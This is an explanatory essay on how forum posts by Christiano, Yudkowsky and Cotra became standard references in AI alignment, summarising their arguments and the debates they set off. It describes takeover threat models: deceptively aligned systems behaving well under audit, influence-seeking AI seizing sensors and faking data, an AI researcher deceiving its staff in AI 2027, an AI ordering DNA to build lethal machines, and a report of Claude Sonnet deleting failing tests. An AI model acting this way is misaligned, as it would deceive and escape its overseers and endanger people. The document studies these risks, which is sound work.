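# How single essays became standard references in AI alignment

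## What counts as a standard essay, and where these essays appear

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers in the field write papers and books, but they have conducted much of their debate in posts on three linked web forums. Nearly everyone in the field now cites a few of these posts, including people who think they are wrong. The main ones are Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) and Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). No journal had reviewed any of them before readers began citing them.

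In April 2023 Rob Bensinger, who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, wrote that he had been citing *AGI Ruin* to explain why the situation with AI looked lethally dangerous to him. He was not quite happy with it because it was relatively long and focused on specific open technical problems, when he wanted "the basics". So he wrote out ten points of his own.

A standard essay is a single text that supporters and opponents alike cite to identify a position. For example, a writer who is pessimistic about AI can link to one essay instead of setting out a position with several dozen parts. Readers who want the details can follow the link, and those who don't can still tell from the title roughly how worried the writer is. Opponents cite the same essay because they need a fixed version of the pessimistic case to argue against.

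A standard essay need not be the best statement of its position, even in its author's eyes. Yudkowsky introduces *AGI Ruin* as "a poorly organized list of individual rants", which he published because he had failed several times to write a better one. He also says that readers need a different introduction if they do not already know about orthogonality (the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any goal makes resources and survival useful).

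### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not qualify because it only evaluates sequences of board positions. A single system that could do the work of a chemist, a tax lawyer and a software engineer would be a much better candidate. Cotra prefers the term "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future through an explosion in research and development.

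An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that it is not carried out. This counts as a takeover if nobody can ever regain that power, even if there was no battle.

Writers often split alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing the right training objective. Suppose a video site trains its recommendation system to maximise minutes watched, and the system succeeds by showing people videos they later wish they had not seen. The company chose the wrong objective. Inner alignment means getting a system that pursues the objective it was trained on. A program rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game may learn only to run to the right if the coin is always at the right-hand edge. If the coin is then moved, the program runs past it, even though the objective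 was right.

Deceptive alignment is a worse case of the second problem, in which a system behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it holds. For example, a bookkeeping system might aim to move money where its owners would not want it. If it can tell an audit from an ordinary day, it can keep perfect books during audits, and more audits of the same kind would only make the owners more confident.

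People who write about alignment set different standards for success. Yudkowsky, who calls alignment lethally difficult, sets a very low one. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as solved if there are any survivors. He does not require a proof of safety or a machine with exactly human values. An AGI that met this standard could still be a terrible failure by the everyday definition. His claim is therefore stronger than it first sounds, because he expects developers to miss even this standard.

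With these terms the three essays are quick to place:

- Christiano posted his on 17 March 2019, and it takes about ten minutes to read. He argues that catastrophe will probably not be a surprise coup by a malicious machine. He expects either a slow loss of control, as machine learning gets better at whatever people can measure, or a sudden breakdown once influence-seeking patterns dominate AI systems.
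- Yudkowsky's appeared in June 2022 as a list of 43 numbered points, with three preliminary ones numbered −3 to −1. He argues that with present techniques, and only one try at the first dangerous level of capability, humanity is not on course to build an AGI that leaves anyone alive.
- Cotra published hers on 18 July 2022, and it is the longest of the three. She takes the most straightforward route to transformative AI that she can imagine, which is to train one large network on many different tasks with human feedback, and argues that it likely ends in takeover unless developers add measures aimed at preventing one.

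### The forums

LessWrong is the oldest of the three forums. Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and he brought his interest in AI to it. Anyone with an email address can open an account and write about practically anything. Moderators review a new user's first contribution and may reject it. They also sort new posts. A post can go on the Frontpage, the list visitors see by default, if it is broadly relevant, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade.

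Readers then do most of the sorting by voting posts and comments up or down. The resulting score is called karma. Users who have earned more karma cast heavier votes, so the score usually exceeds the number of voters. LessWrong asks people to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this", which is different from "this is correct". In 2022 the site added a separate vote for agreement, but only for comments. An essay may therefore get high karma from readers who thought it was wrong but well worth arguing with.

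Each week, moderators also curate about three posts they consider especially well written or important, marking them with a star and emailing them to subscribers. By January 2025 the mailing list had passed 30,000 addresses, and typically more than half of subscribers opened the emails. Christiano's essay is among the curated posts, though the mailing list was presumably shorter in 2019.

The second forum is much harder to join. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, describes a site launched in 2018 for researchers, with about 50 to 100 members who can post without review. Everyone else submits posts to a queue and gets a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Working on alignment for a living does not guarantee membership. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* raised this issue, and the reply quoted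 the application form's statement that the forum accepts "very few new members".

The Alignment Forum's review of submissions is less restrictive than it seems. The LessWrong team runs both sites on one database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. A submission awaiting review is already public on LessWrong, and it stays there if it is rejected. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. Each site has separate karma scores. Christiano's essay has had 437 karma on LessWrong and 106 on the Alignment Forum, and the FAQ lists it first among its examples of top-voted posts.

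The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Users need no karma to post there, but a moderator checks each newcomer's first post, mainly to stop spam. Users with 100 karma on LessWrong can automatically copy a post from one site to the other. The author's later edits carry over to the copy, but the comments do not. *AGI Ruin* is on both sites, so a reader of one may never see an objection made on the other.

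In November 2019 the EA Forum and LessWrong both announced an experimental feature called pingbacks, LessWrong in *LW Team Updates November 2019*. When one post links to another on the same forum, the software records the link and lists it with the older post. Pingbacks are the nearest thing the forums have to a citation index, and Raemon's *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023) uses them that way, ranking *AGI Ruin* first among the posts of 2022. The count leaves out mentions in newspapers, podcasts and academic papers, and it doesn't distinguish admirers' links from critics' links.

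### What a journal does that a forum does not

A journal editor reads a submission and may reject it at once. Otherwise, the editor sends it to two or three specialist referees, usually anonymous to the author, and asks them whether the claims hold up. They recommend acceptance, rejection or, very often, changes. The author must make the changes or explain to the editor why not, and the paper appears only when the editor is satisfied. Referees miss plenty of errors and the process can take many months, but it gives a few experts whom the author did not choose some power to hold a paper back before the public sees it.

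A forum post goes through no selection on its merits before publication, no anonymous refereeing, and no compulsory revision. The moderators' initial review screens newcomers and checks whether a post fits the site, and none of these essays came from a newcomer. The Alignment Forum's queue is closer to selection, but it applies only to non-members, whose posts are already public by that stage.

The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong chose to have work reviewed after publication. The AI Alignment Forum says that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a forum now does better because it offers immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", which it also calls "peer review", in quotation marks. LessWrong likewise describes its yearly Review, in which users nominate, criticise and vote on older posts, as "kind of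 like our site's peer review process".

Commenters can still do a referee's work. Under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman objected that its phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into picturing a future in which no robot armies ever seize control. He had evidence in an article already published by the news site Vox, which described human irrelevance rather than extinction and took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano had meant power in general, including military power. He replied that Vox had made a mistake, that he had miscommunicated the end state, and that the word "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea, "so I should change that".

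The word is still in the opening lines. An editor could have required the change before publication, but Shulman could only ask for it, and by then a large outlet had repeated the misreading. His objection is also in a long thread under the post, which is harder to cite than the post itself, so many people who know the essay have probably never seen the correction.

Authors on LessWrong have some power over their critics that no journal gives them. A user with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own Frontpage posts and ban particular people from commenting there, though the rule doesn't show how often anyone does so.

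### A working test

An essay is a standard reference when people who disagree with it cite it, its title or numbering is used as shorthand, and later writers define their positions in contrast to it. High karma is not enough, since many posts with high karma have little lasting influence.

*AGI Ruin* shows all three. Noosphere89 (2024) answered it more than two years after it appeared, in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, a long post that began as a comment. The numbering has been useful enough that *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* rearranges the whole list to make each point quicker to read and reference. Bensinger begins his ten points by explaining how they differ from Yudkowsky's.

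Later writers borrow the wording of the other two essays more than their numbers. Readers of Christiano say "Part I" or "Part II" and expect others to know which catastrophe they mean. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022) argues that disaster is likely by default "in the absence of specific countermeasures", a phrase close to Cotra's title. Being a standard reference is a matter of degree, and an echo of a title is arguably weaker evidence of it than a point-by-point rebuttal.

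None of these signs shows that anyone accepts the argument. Noosphere89's post links to *AGI Ruin* to disagree with it, and Bensinger, who largely agrees, would have stressed other things. Nor does a citation show that people have read the text. In June 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, recommended Cotra's essay on Twitter as the best piece she knew on why many machine learning people are pessimistic, but said readers needed only the short summary at the top.

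Having one text stand for a subject also has a drawback, which a reader of *What failure looks like* noticed early. Wei Dai, whose list of further disaster scenarios is the top-rated comment under Christiano's essay, worried that a vivid story about one risk easily sticks in readers' minds until they take it for the main or only danger from AI.

Before the forum essays, the reference text was often a book, above all Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published by Oxford University Press. Since then, both books and posts have served as references. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), an explicitly incomplete bibliography, has nineteen entries, including Bostrom's book, three other books, and Christiano's post. Publication by a respected press did not guarantee that anyone had checked the reasoning. Between 2018 and 2020, Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford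 researcher who took the risks seriously, complained that the classic arguments, including Bostrom's, had received surprisingly little detailed scrutiny given how much people relied on them when choosing careers and giving money.

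## The failure stories of 2019 and 2025

Christiano said that none of the concerns in *What failure looks like* was new. He assumed that companies and governments would be using AI fairly widely before anything went badly wrong. If progress turned out to be much faster, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside a single AI lab.

### Part I: you get what you measure

If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages, see which ones work, and use more of those. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country more like the one he wants to live in. You can't quickly tell which attempts helped, so you have to understand what you are doing.

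Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help people pursue goals that are easy to measure over short periods much more than other goals. For example, he expects it to help more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime.

If a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60 percent of them, the police record 600. More patrols might prevent 100 burglaries, which would lower the recorded number to 540. A longer report form might cut the reporting rate to 40 percent, which would lower the recorded number to 400 without preventing any burglaries. At that reporting rate, the police would record only 560 burglaries even if the true number rose to 1,400. A system trained to reduce the recorded number will therefore favour the longer form over more patrols.

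The city would probably notice and could start asking residents in a yearly survey whether they had been victims. A commenter under the essay used almost the same example to argue that the danger is modest, because officials would quickly see the effect of the longer forms and would patch the system many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed.

Christiano agrees that such repairs work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people need AI to design the repairs too, and they have to judge that AI by something they can measure. In his example, automated law enforcement ends up hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. His disagreement with the commenter depends mostly on how fast this complexity would grow, which he doesn't estimate.

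The same thing happens elsewhere in the story. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to do good with their money, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have. People do get richer for a while, so educated observers can't agree whether things are going badly. Some governments slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Humanity eventually loses the ability to steer its own future, and there may never be a day when everyone recognises the loss.

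### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training tries a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. A reply under the essay shows how this can select for deceptive alignment. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the very long run scores well in training to further that goal, so training keeps it, even though nobody rewarded it for wanting paperclips.

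Christiano says he doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes systems gradually, so it may produce one that is roughly trying to do the right thing before any system is clever enough to gain from pretending. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

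Such systems would be hard to remove. If a company gives more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can only catch a system while they understand more than it does. Once AI does most of the inspecting, the company has to worry that the inspectors also only seem nice.

At first the influence-seeking systems earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. A few fail in public, for example when an automated company disappears with the money. People fix these small failures, but if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would frighten them into an expensive response. Meanwhile society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.

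Christiano thinks that at that point the systems can gain more by grabbing influence after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures. These push other systems into conditions they never met in training, and those systems fail too. The failures might look like an ordinary disaster at first, but afterwards people probably can't get rid of the influence-seeking systems.

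One reader called this the classic "treacherous turn", spread across many systems in society instead of one. Bostrom uses the term for the moment when an AI that has been cooperating becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

### The objections in the comments

Besides his complaint about vivid stories, Wei Dai mainly objected that the essay left out other ways for AI to go wrong. Christiano replied that two of Dai's five scenarios would make his own story worse, and that the other three were separate problems from making AI systems try to do what people want. Dai wasn't satisfied with this division, because he thought AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane was an extreme case of Part I, since persuasion is so easy to measure.

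In response to Carl Shulman's objection about robot armies, Christiano clarified that Part I described only the last period in which people could still have changed course. He expected a robot takeover fairly soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, and admitted that the closing sentence of Part I, about our values surviving as one force among many, was misleading. He also said that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing the failures that come closest to success. Someone who expects failure by a wide margin would naturally tell a more violent story.

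Shulman doubted that the middle ground was stable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought they would go on to lose nearly everything. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. His estimate fell in between only because he was uncertain. If he knew that people would fail completely, he would put the loss close to 100 percent.

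Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked why the systems in Part II would want a catastrophe at all. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from one, so they should police each other. The world's leaders could already cause havoc by all launching coups at once, he pointed out, but that doesn't make it likely. Dai answered with China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power without much of an agreement between them. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system were as powerful as a company is today, and fairly easy if each were as powerful as a country.

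Several readers asked what AI adds to problems that societies already have. Organisations have always chased bad targets, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the essay might be describing the present. Christiano replied that machine learning is mostly trying many things and doing more of what works, so it makes the existing problem worse. He conceded that this is true of current methods but not necessarily of AI in general.

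One reader returned to the essay to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems and found them too vague to use. The essay doesn't specify whether the AIs would need to control the military or just basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate, and these gaps made the reader less confident in the scenario. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it applies even if every step of the argument is plausible.

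### The misreading of Part I

Many readers thought Part I was about simple tools and Part II was about scheming agents. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Ngo (2021) treated Part I as a warning about narrow systems that companies train on easy metrics, and argued that such systems were unlikely to cause a lasting catastrophe. Christiano replied in the comments that he had not intended this distinction. The systems in both parts understand the world in detail and pursue goals.

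The confusion came partly from a phrase in Part I about reasoning "honed by trial-and-error". Ngo took it to describe machines that try things until something works. Christiano meant that people use trial and error to choose the systems. They don't understand what goes on inside the systems, so they test many and keep the ones with good results. In Part I the chosen system pursues something like the results that people measured, and in Part II it pursues something else. Christiano expected real failures to be a mixture of the two.

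It matters which reading is right, because if a recommendation system is just a crude tool, its owners can replace it when they notice the harm. Ngo asked why people in the Part I scenario couldn't do the same, and keep working on alignment until they had something better. Christiano answered that change might be so fast that they would have only a few years, and that they might fail when they tried to replace the systems. He also said it was an error to leave out what happens after the period of explosive growth, which he had skipped because he thought the important decisions would already have been made.

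They still disagreed about what a system would learn. Ngo expected training on many different instructions to produce a general habit of following instructions, especially since a system is bad at fooling people for most of its training. Christiano thought the system could just as easily learn to do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly. The two habits produce the same behavior until the system finds a way to get a high rating for bad work.

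Ngo withdrew the argument, deleting the section from the EA Forum copy of his post and leaving it on the Alignment Forum with a note that he had misread Christiano. The misreading also affected a summary that people might read instead of the original. In July 2020 Ben Pace had cut the essay to half its length and its comments to less than a tenth. He called the essay's two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action", and wrote that the systems take clear adversarial action only in the second, while in the first they are just trying to do their jobs very well. A reader later posted a correction under the summary, saying that the systems in Part I are neither narrow nor non-agentic. Another objected that "enemy" suggests hatred, when the systems merely have other goals and people are in the way.

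### Stories that followed

Other writers adapted Christiano's title. Later posts include *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, the more hopeful *What success looks like*, and *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk (and alignment is not the solution)*. Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, changed the argument most, with new stories they posted within about a week of each other in spring 2021.

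In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines companies that automate their management. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, so nobody can show in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

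Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off the rest keep going, so you may have to change the whole group's mind to stop one person from arriving. In his stories, competition to produce keeps the process going. Making each AI system safer might therefore not be enough, and he wants researchers to work on reducing the competitive pressure as well.

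Christiano agreed that competition matters, but he argued that a company with aligned AI would also automate, trade with the others and produce about as efficiently as possible. He asked why it would then use its resources against the interests of its own shareholders. His question suggests that Critch's story needs misaligned machines, and that competition only explains why people hand so much over to them.

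*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) supplied many of the details that readers had found missing from the first essay. In the story, a financial adviser puts his client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can fake the messages coming out of it. People fix each problem by adding more cameras, more audits, and large penalties for any fraud discovered later.

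The fixes work for a long time. People are healthier and happier by every measure they have, but they no longer understand the factories, treaties or systems that protect them. They train AI watchdogs to warn them of trouble but can't tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, machines seize the sensors and datacentres, replace the incoming data with images that show everything going perfectly, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

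This ending rules out the misunderstanding that Shulman complained about. It also shows how Part I could end in violence without any system secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, since every machine in the story is still trying to make things look good. Christiano did not offer the story as his forecast. He guessed that its alignment problem was harder, its society more competent and its outcome worse than he expected, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile. He considered the machines' neat pursuit of their training objectives one of the least realistic parts, and suspected that a real society would be in a complete mess much earlier. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, again begins with AI systems so fast, numerous and expert that people can't follow what is going on.

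### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) moved the argument further from the behaviour of individual machines. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. If AI replaces human workers, officials and artists, these institutions no longer depend on people and have much less reason to provide what people want. This could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly.

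Kulveit and colleagues use the economy to illustrate disempowerment. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, and roughly 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. A person can buy coffee because she has money, which she mostly gets by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere and the economy gradually stops producing for her. She might still live well for a while on investments or government payments, which they call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

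States lose their reasons to help their citizens in a similar way. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens than one that lives on income tax, and usually listens to them less. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire, but a government with automated police and taxes on AI profits would not need its citizens' money or cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem, using one institution to correct another can just move it elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the state gains economic influence over people, who have lost their economic influence over it. Companies that profit from automation will also spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

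This version doesn't depend on the gap between a measure and the thing it stands for, which was central to Part I, or on the hidden goals of Part II, so it is harder to answer with better training methods. But Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. If everyone had an AI adviser that was truly on their side, the advisers would presumably warn them about the trap and help them negotiate a way out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that anyone who resisted would lose to competitors who didn't, so the main question is whether well-advised people could make agreements fast enough and enforce them.

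Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects as a sociologist that the paper's feedback loops only ever make things worse, and that it depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they think is coming. A rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money and bring the bank down, and fear of AI could likewise produce strikes, bans or new political parties long before the machines are capable of what people fear. The criticism is fair as to the paper's emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and why it might fail. Christiano's 2019 essay also describes populist movements and governments that slow AI down, but neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues show that such resistance would be too weak.

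### AI 2027: a story with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Each generation of its AI agents speeds up the research that produces the next. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, a system that can do the work of its best engineers much faster and more cheaply. By September it has a superhuman AI researcher, which turns out to be misaligned and to have been deceiving the staff.

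The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps going because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds safer systems, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. Jedlička counts *AI 2027* among the conventional accounts of rapid takeover. It has a lot in common with Part II, but most of the action takes place inside one lab over a few months, which is the fast case that Christiano mentioned but set aside.

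The authors supported the dates with a quantitative model based partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. The authors put a lot of weight on the possibility that the doublings would speed up, each taking 10 percent less time than the last.

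In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist called titotal published a long critique of the model, whose main targets included the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The total never exceeds 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite within a fixed time. The starting point hardly matters. The following figures assume a first doubling of five months and a target of about 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

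| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay at five months | Time if each is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 14 | 70 months | 39 months |
| One minute | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |

If today's systems had a horizon sixty times shorter, the predicted arrival would be two and a half years later with steady doublings, but only five months later with the accelerating curve. The accelerating forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the past data badly and that the authors had given too little reason for choosing it.

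The authors accepted some of the criticisms but continued to defend accelerating growth. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling would never reach one. This is a reasonable argument that growth in the horizon must accelerate at some point if such systems ever arrive. It doesn't show that the acceleration comes soon, or that 10 percent is the right figure. In December 2025 they released a replacement model, which predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

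Early in 2026, the AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If the whole scenario ran at that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027. The team graded its own predictions, but it had published them in advance, so anyone else can grade them too.

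Nobody could grade *What failure looks like* in this way. It has no dates, and much of what it predicts for the early years, such as rising wealth and good reports, would also happen if everything were going well. Researchers can still test parts of it by comparing a measure such as recorded crime with an expensive independent survey, or by training systems in a laboratory and looking for hidden goals. But negative results would not oblige Christiano to admit he was wrong by any particular date.

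The dates in *AI 2027* make it easier to prove wrong, but mostly about speed. Its predictions for 2025 were about what AI systems would be able to do and how much companies would spend on them. Even if all of these had been correct, they would not have shown that the company's AI researcher would deceive its staff in 2027. A superhuman coder that arrives in 2028 could also be just as dangerous as one that arrives in 2027.

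## The list of lethalities and the answers to its arguments

*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky posted on 5 June 2022, is a list of 43 reasons why people would lose control of a powerful AI even if they tried to keep it. It has no dates and hardly any story. Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in every field) within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turned out to work. His complaint is that nobody has that textbook and people will have to succeed on the first serious try.

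The list has six parts:

- Points 1 to 9 are about strategy. AI will not stop at the human level, since AlphaZero passed everything people knew about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. An AI with an internet connection could email DNA sequences to a lab, persuade someone to mix the proteins that came back, and end up with tiny machines that kill everyone at once.
- Points 10 to 15 are about the shift from the safe conditions in which developers train a system to the dangerous ones in which it has to work.
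- Points 16 to 24 are about outer and inner alignment. They end by rejecting two general strategies. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and the other is to build a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down.
- Points 25 to 33 are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.
- Points 34 to 36 dismiss other schemes, such as having AI systems check each other or keeping one on a sealed computer.
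- Points 37 to 43 are about the field of AI safety, which Yudkowsky thinks has no plan and makes almost no real progress.

Christiano's reply of 19 June, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and very little chance that people would keep control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm. But he puts the risk of losing control in this way at about 20 percent, while Yudkowsky's list implies near certainty.

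### The argument as a chain

Yudkowsky didn't arrange his points as a single argument, but six of them fit together as one:

| Link | Points | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure at a dangerous level of capability, nobody is left to try again | 3 | Developers can learn from the failure |
| Someone has to use an AGI for a pivotal act | 6 | Developers may get by with weaker and safer systems |
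| Good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to hold in dangerous ones | 10 | Developers can test a system in the conditions that matter |
| Training a system on an objective doesn't make it pursue that objective | 16 | Developers only have to choose the right objective |
| Abilities carry over to new conditions better than alignment does | 21 | An aligned system may stay aligned as it improves |
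| Nobody can read a system's internals well enough to find and fix bad goals | 25–27 | Developers may catch a bad system before they use it |

The list's conclusion depends on points 3 and 10, that people must succeed the first time and in conditions they couldn't practise in. Points 16 and 21 are the reasons to expect failure. The points on the pivotal act and on interpretability rule out ways to avoid that failure. A reader could reject both and still think the danger was large, but not that it was nearly certain.

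If a reader thinks each of the six links is 90 percent likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is only about 53 percent. Yudkowsky's allies reject this way of counting. Bensinger, following Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that many separate routes lead to disaster and that survival requires a long run of things to go right. Christiano replies that there are also many routes to survival, because only one approach to alignment has to work. He adds that people trying to solve alignment certainly exist, while AI systems trying to cause trouble will exist only if people have already failed at part of the problem. Neither way of counting is much use until someone has examined the individual links.

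### One critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from point 3. Scientists usually solve hard problems after failing many times. He thinks people would solve alignment this way too, within about a hundred years, if they could go back in time whenever an AGI destroyed the world.

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He accuses Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano argues that researchers can already study small models that go wrong, and that they have standards for interpretability that they know they don't yet meet. He worries more about institutions, because companies can build profitable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late.

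Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in point 13, which concerns deceptive alignment. He guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence would first appear after this one, when developers could no longer trust what they saw. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance too. He argued that failing to solve it would be fatal anyway, while solving it would let them go on to study the other problems, so he doesn't think the problems it would hide change the overall odds much.

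The argument resumed in August 2025 in the comments under MIRI's *The Problem*, a new introduction to the risk of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, complained that it relied on AI becoming superhuman very quickly. Yudkowsky denied that speed mattered, and asked readers to imagine raising a dragon in their city. He argued that however much they learned from the baby dragon, the lessons would have to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down, whether it grew up in a day or a decade.

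Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from such a step. But Yudkowsky claimed that the lessons would probably fail. The dragon example doesn't show this, because a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too.

Yudkowsky then described a hypothetical case in which two dozen things change when AI systems become able to kill their makers. If researchers see early signs of twelve of these changes and imagine another six, the remaining six will still surprise them. He added that existing methods were already failing, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting the tests that its code didn't pass.

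The numbers are only an illustration, and whether six surprises would be fatal depends on what they are. Shlegeris thought the step was most frightening if a system was already working against its developers, since it would then hide its plans for as long as hiding helped. He saw no reason why methods that had prevented this would stop working at exactly the level where a system could take over the world. Point 3 therefore shows how much is at stake on the first try, but the conclusion that the try will fail also depends on the later points about goals.

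### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky estimates that two years after one developer has the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He argues that a careful developer therefore solves nothing by building a system as harmless as a sponge, and that someone has to use an AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is an AGI that burns all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be. A system this powerful could also kill everyone, and in point 7 he argues that no use of AGI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop the other developers.

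Christiano thinks the whole idea that a single decisive act is needed is misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the risk without one by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise have exploited to grow.

Christiano also thinks the politics are unrealistic. A company that could destroy the world's chips could equally dictate a new world order, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He expects them to respond strongly. He considers ordinary efforts to change policy a long shot, but gives them better odds of success than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

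A defender of *AGI Ruin* complained in the comments that people had avoided discussing pivotal acts for years. The defender suggested that some had treated alignment as a fun thought experiment, while others wanted to stay respectable and found such acts "weird and scary-sounding". Another commenter replied that many researchers simply expect AI to develop more gradually. A person living through the early stages of Christiano's Part II would want better oversight of existing AI systems and would have little use for a machine that burns chips.

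They also disagree about whether people could check an AI's work. Christiano says that in almost every area of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so people could use ideas from AI systems that are better at research than they are. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an air conditioner. If you gave the design to someone in the thirteenth century, they couldn't tell why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics. Christiano's rule works well for a mathematical proof but less well for a plan whose effects depend on undiscovered facts.

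### What training puts into a system

Developers have to train an AI in safe conditions and hope that the result holds in dangerous ones, because they can't train it by letting it try to kill people and penalising it when it succeeds. Researchers call this change in conditions a distribution shift, like the one a driver faces on the motorway after practising only in an empty car park.

In point 16, Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence for the inner alignment problem. Natural selection had one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of your genes you and your relatives leave behind. Yet it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who invented contraception so they could have sex without having children.

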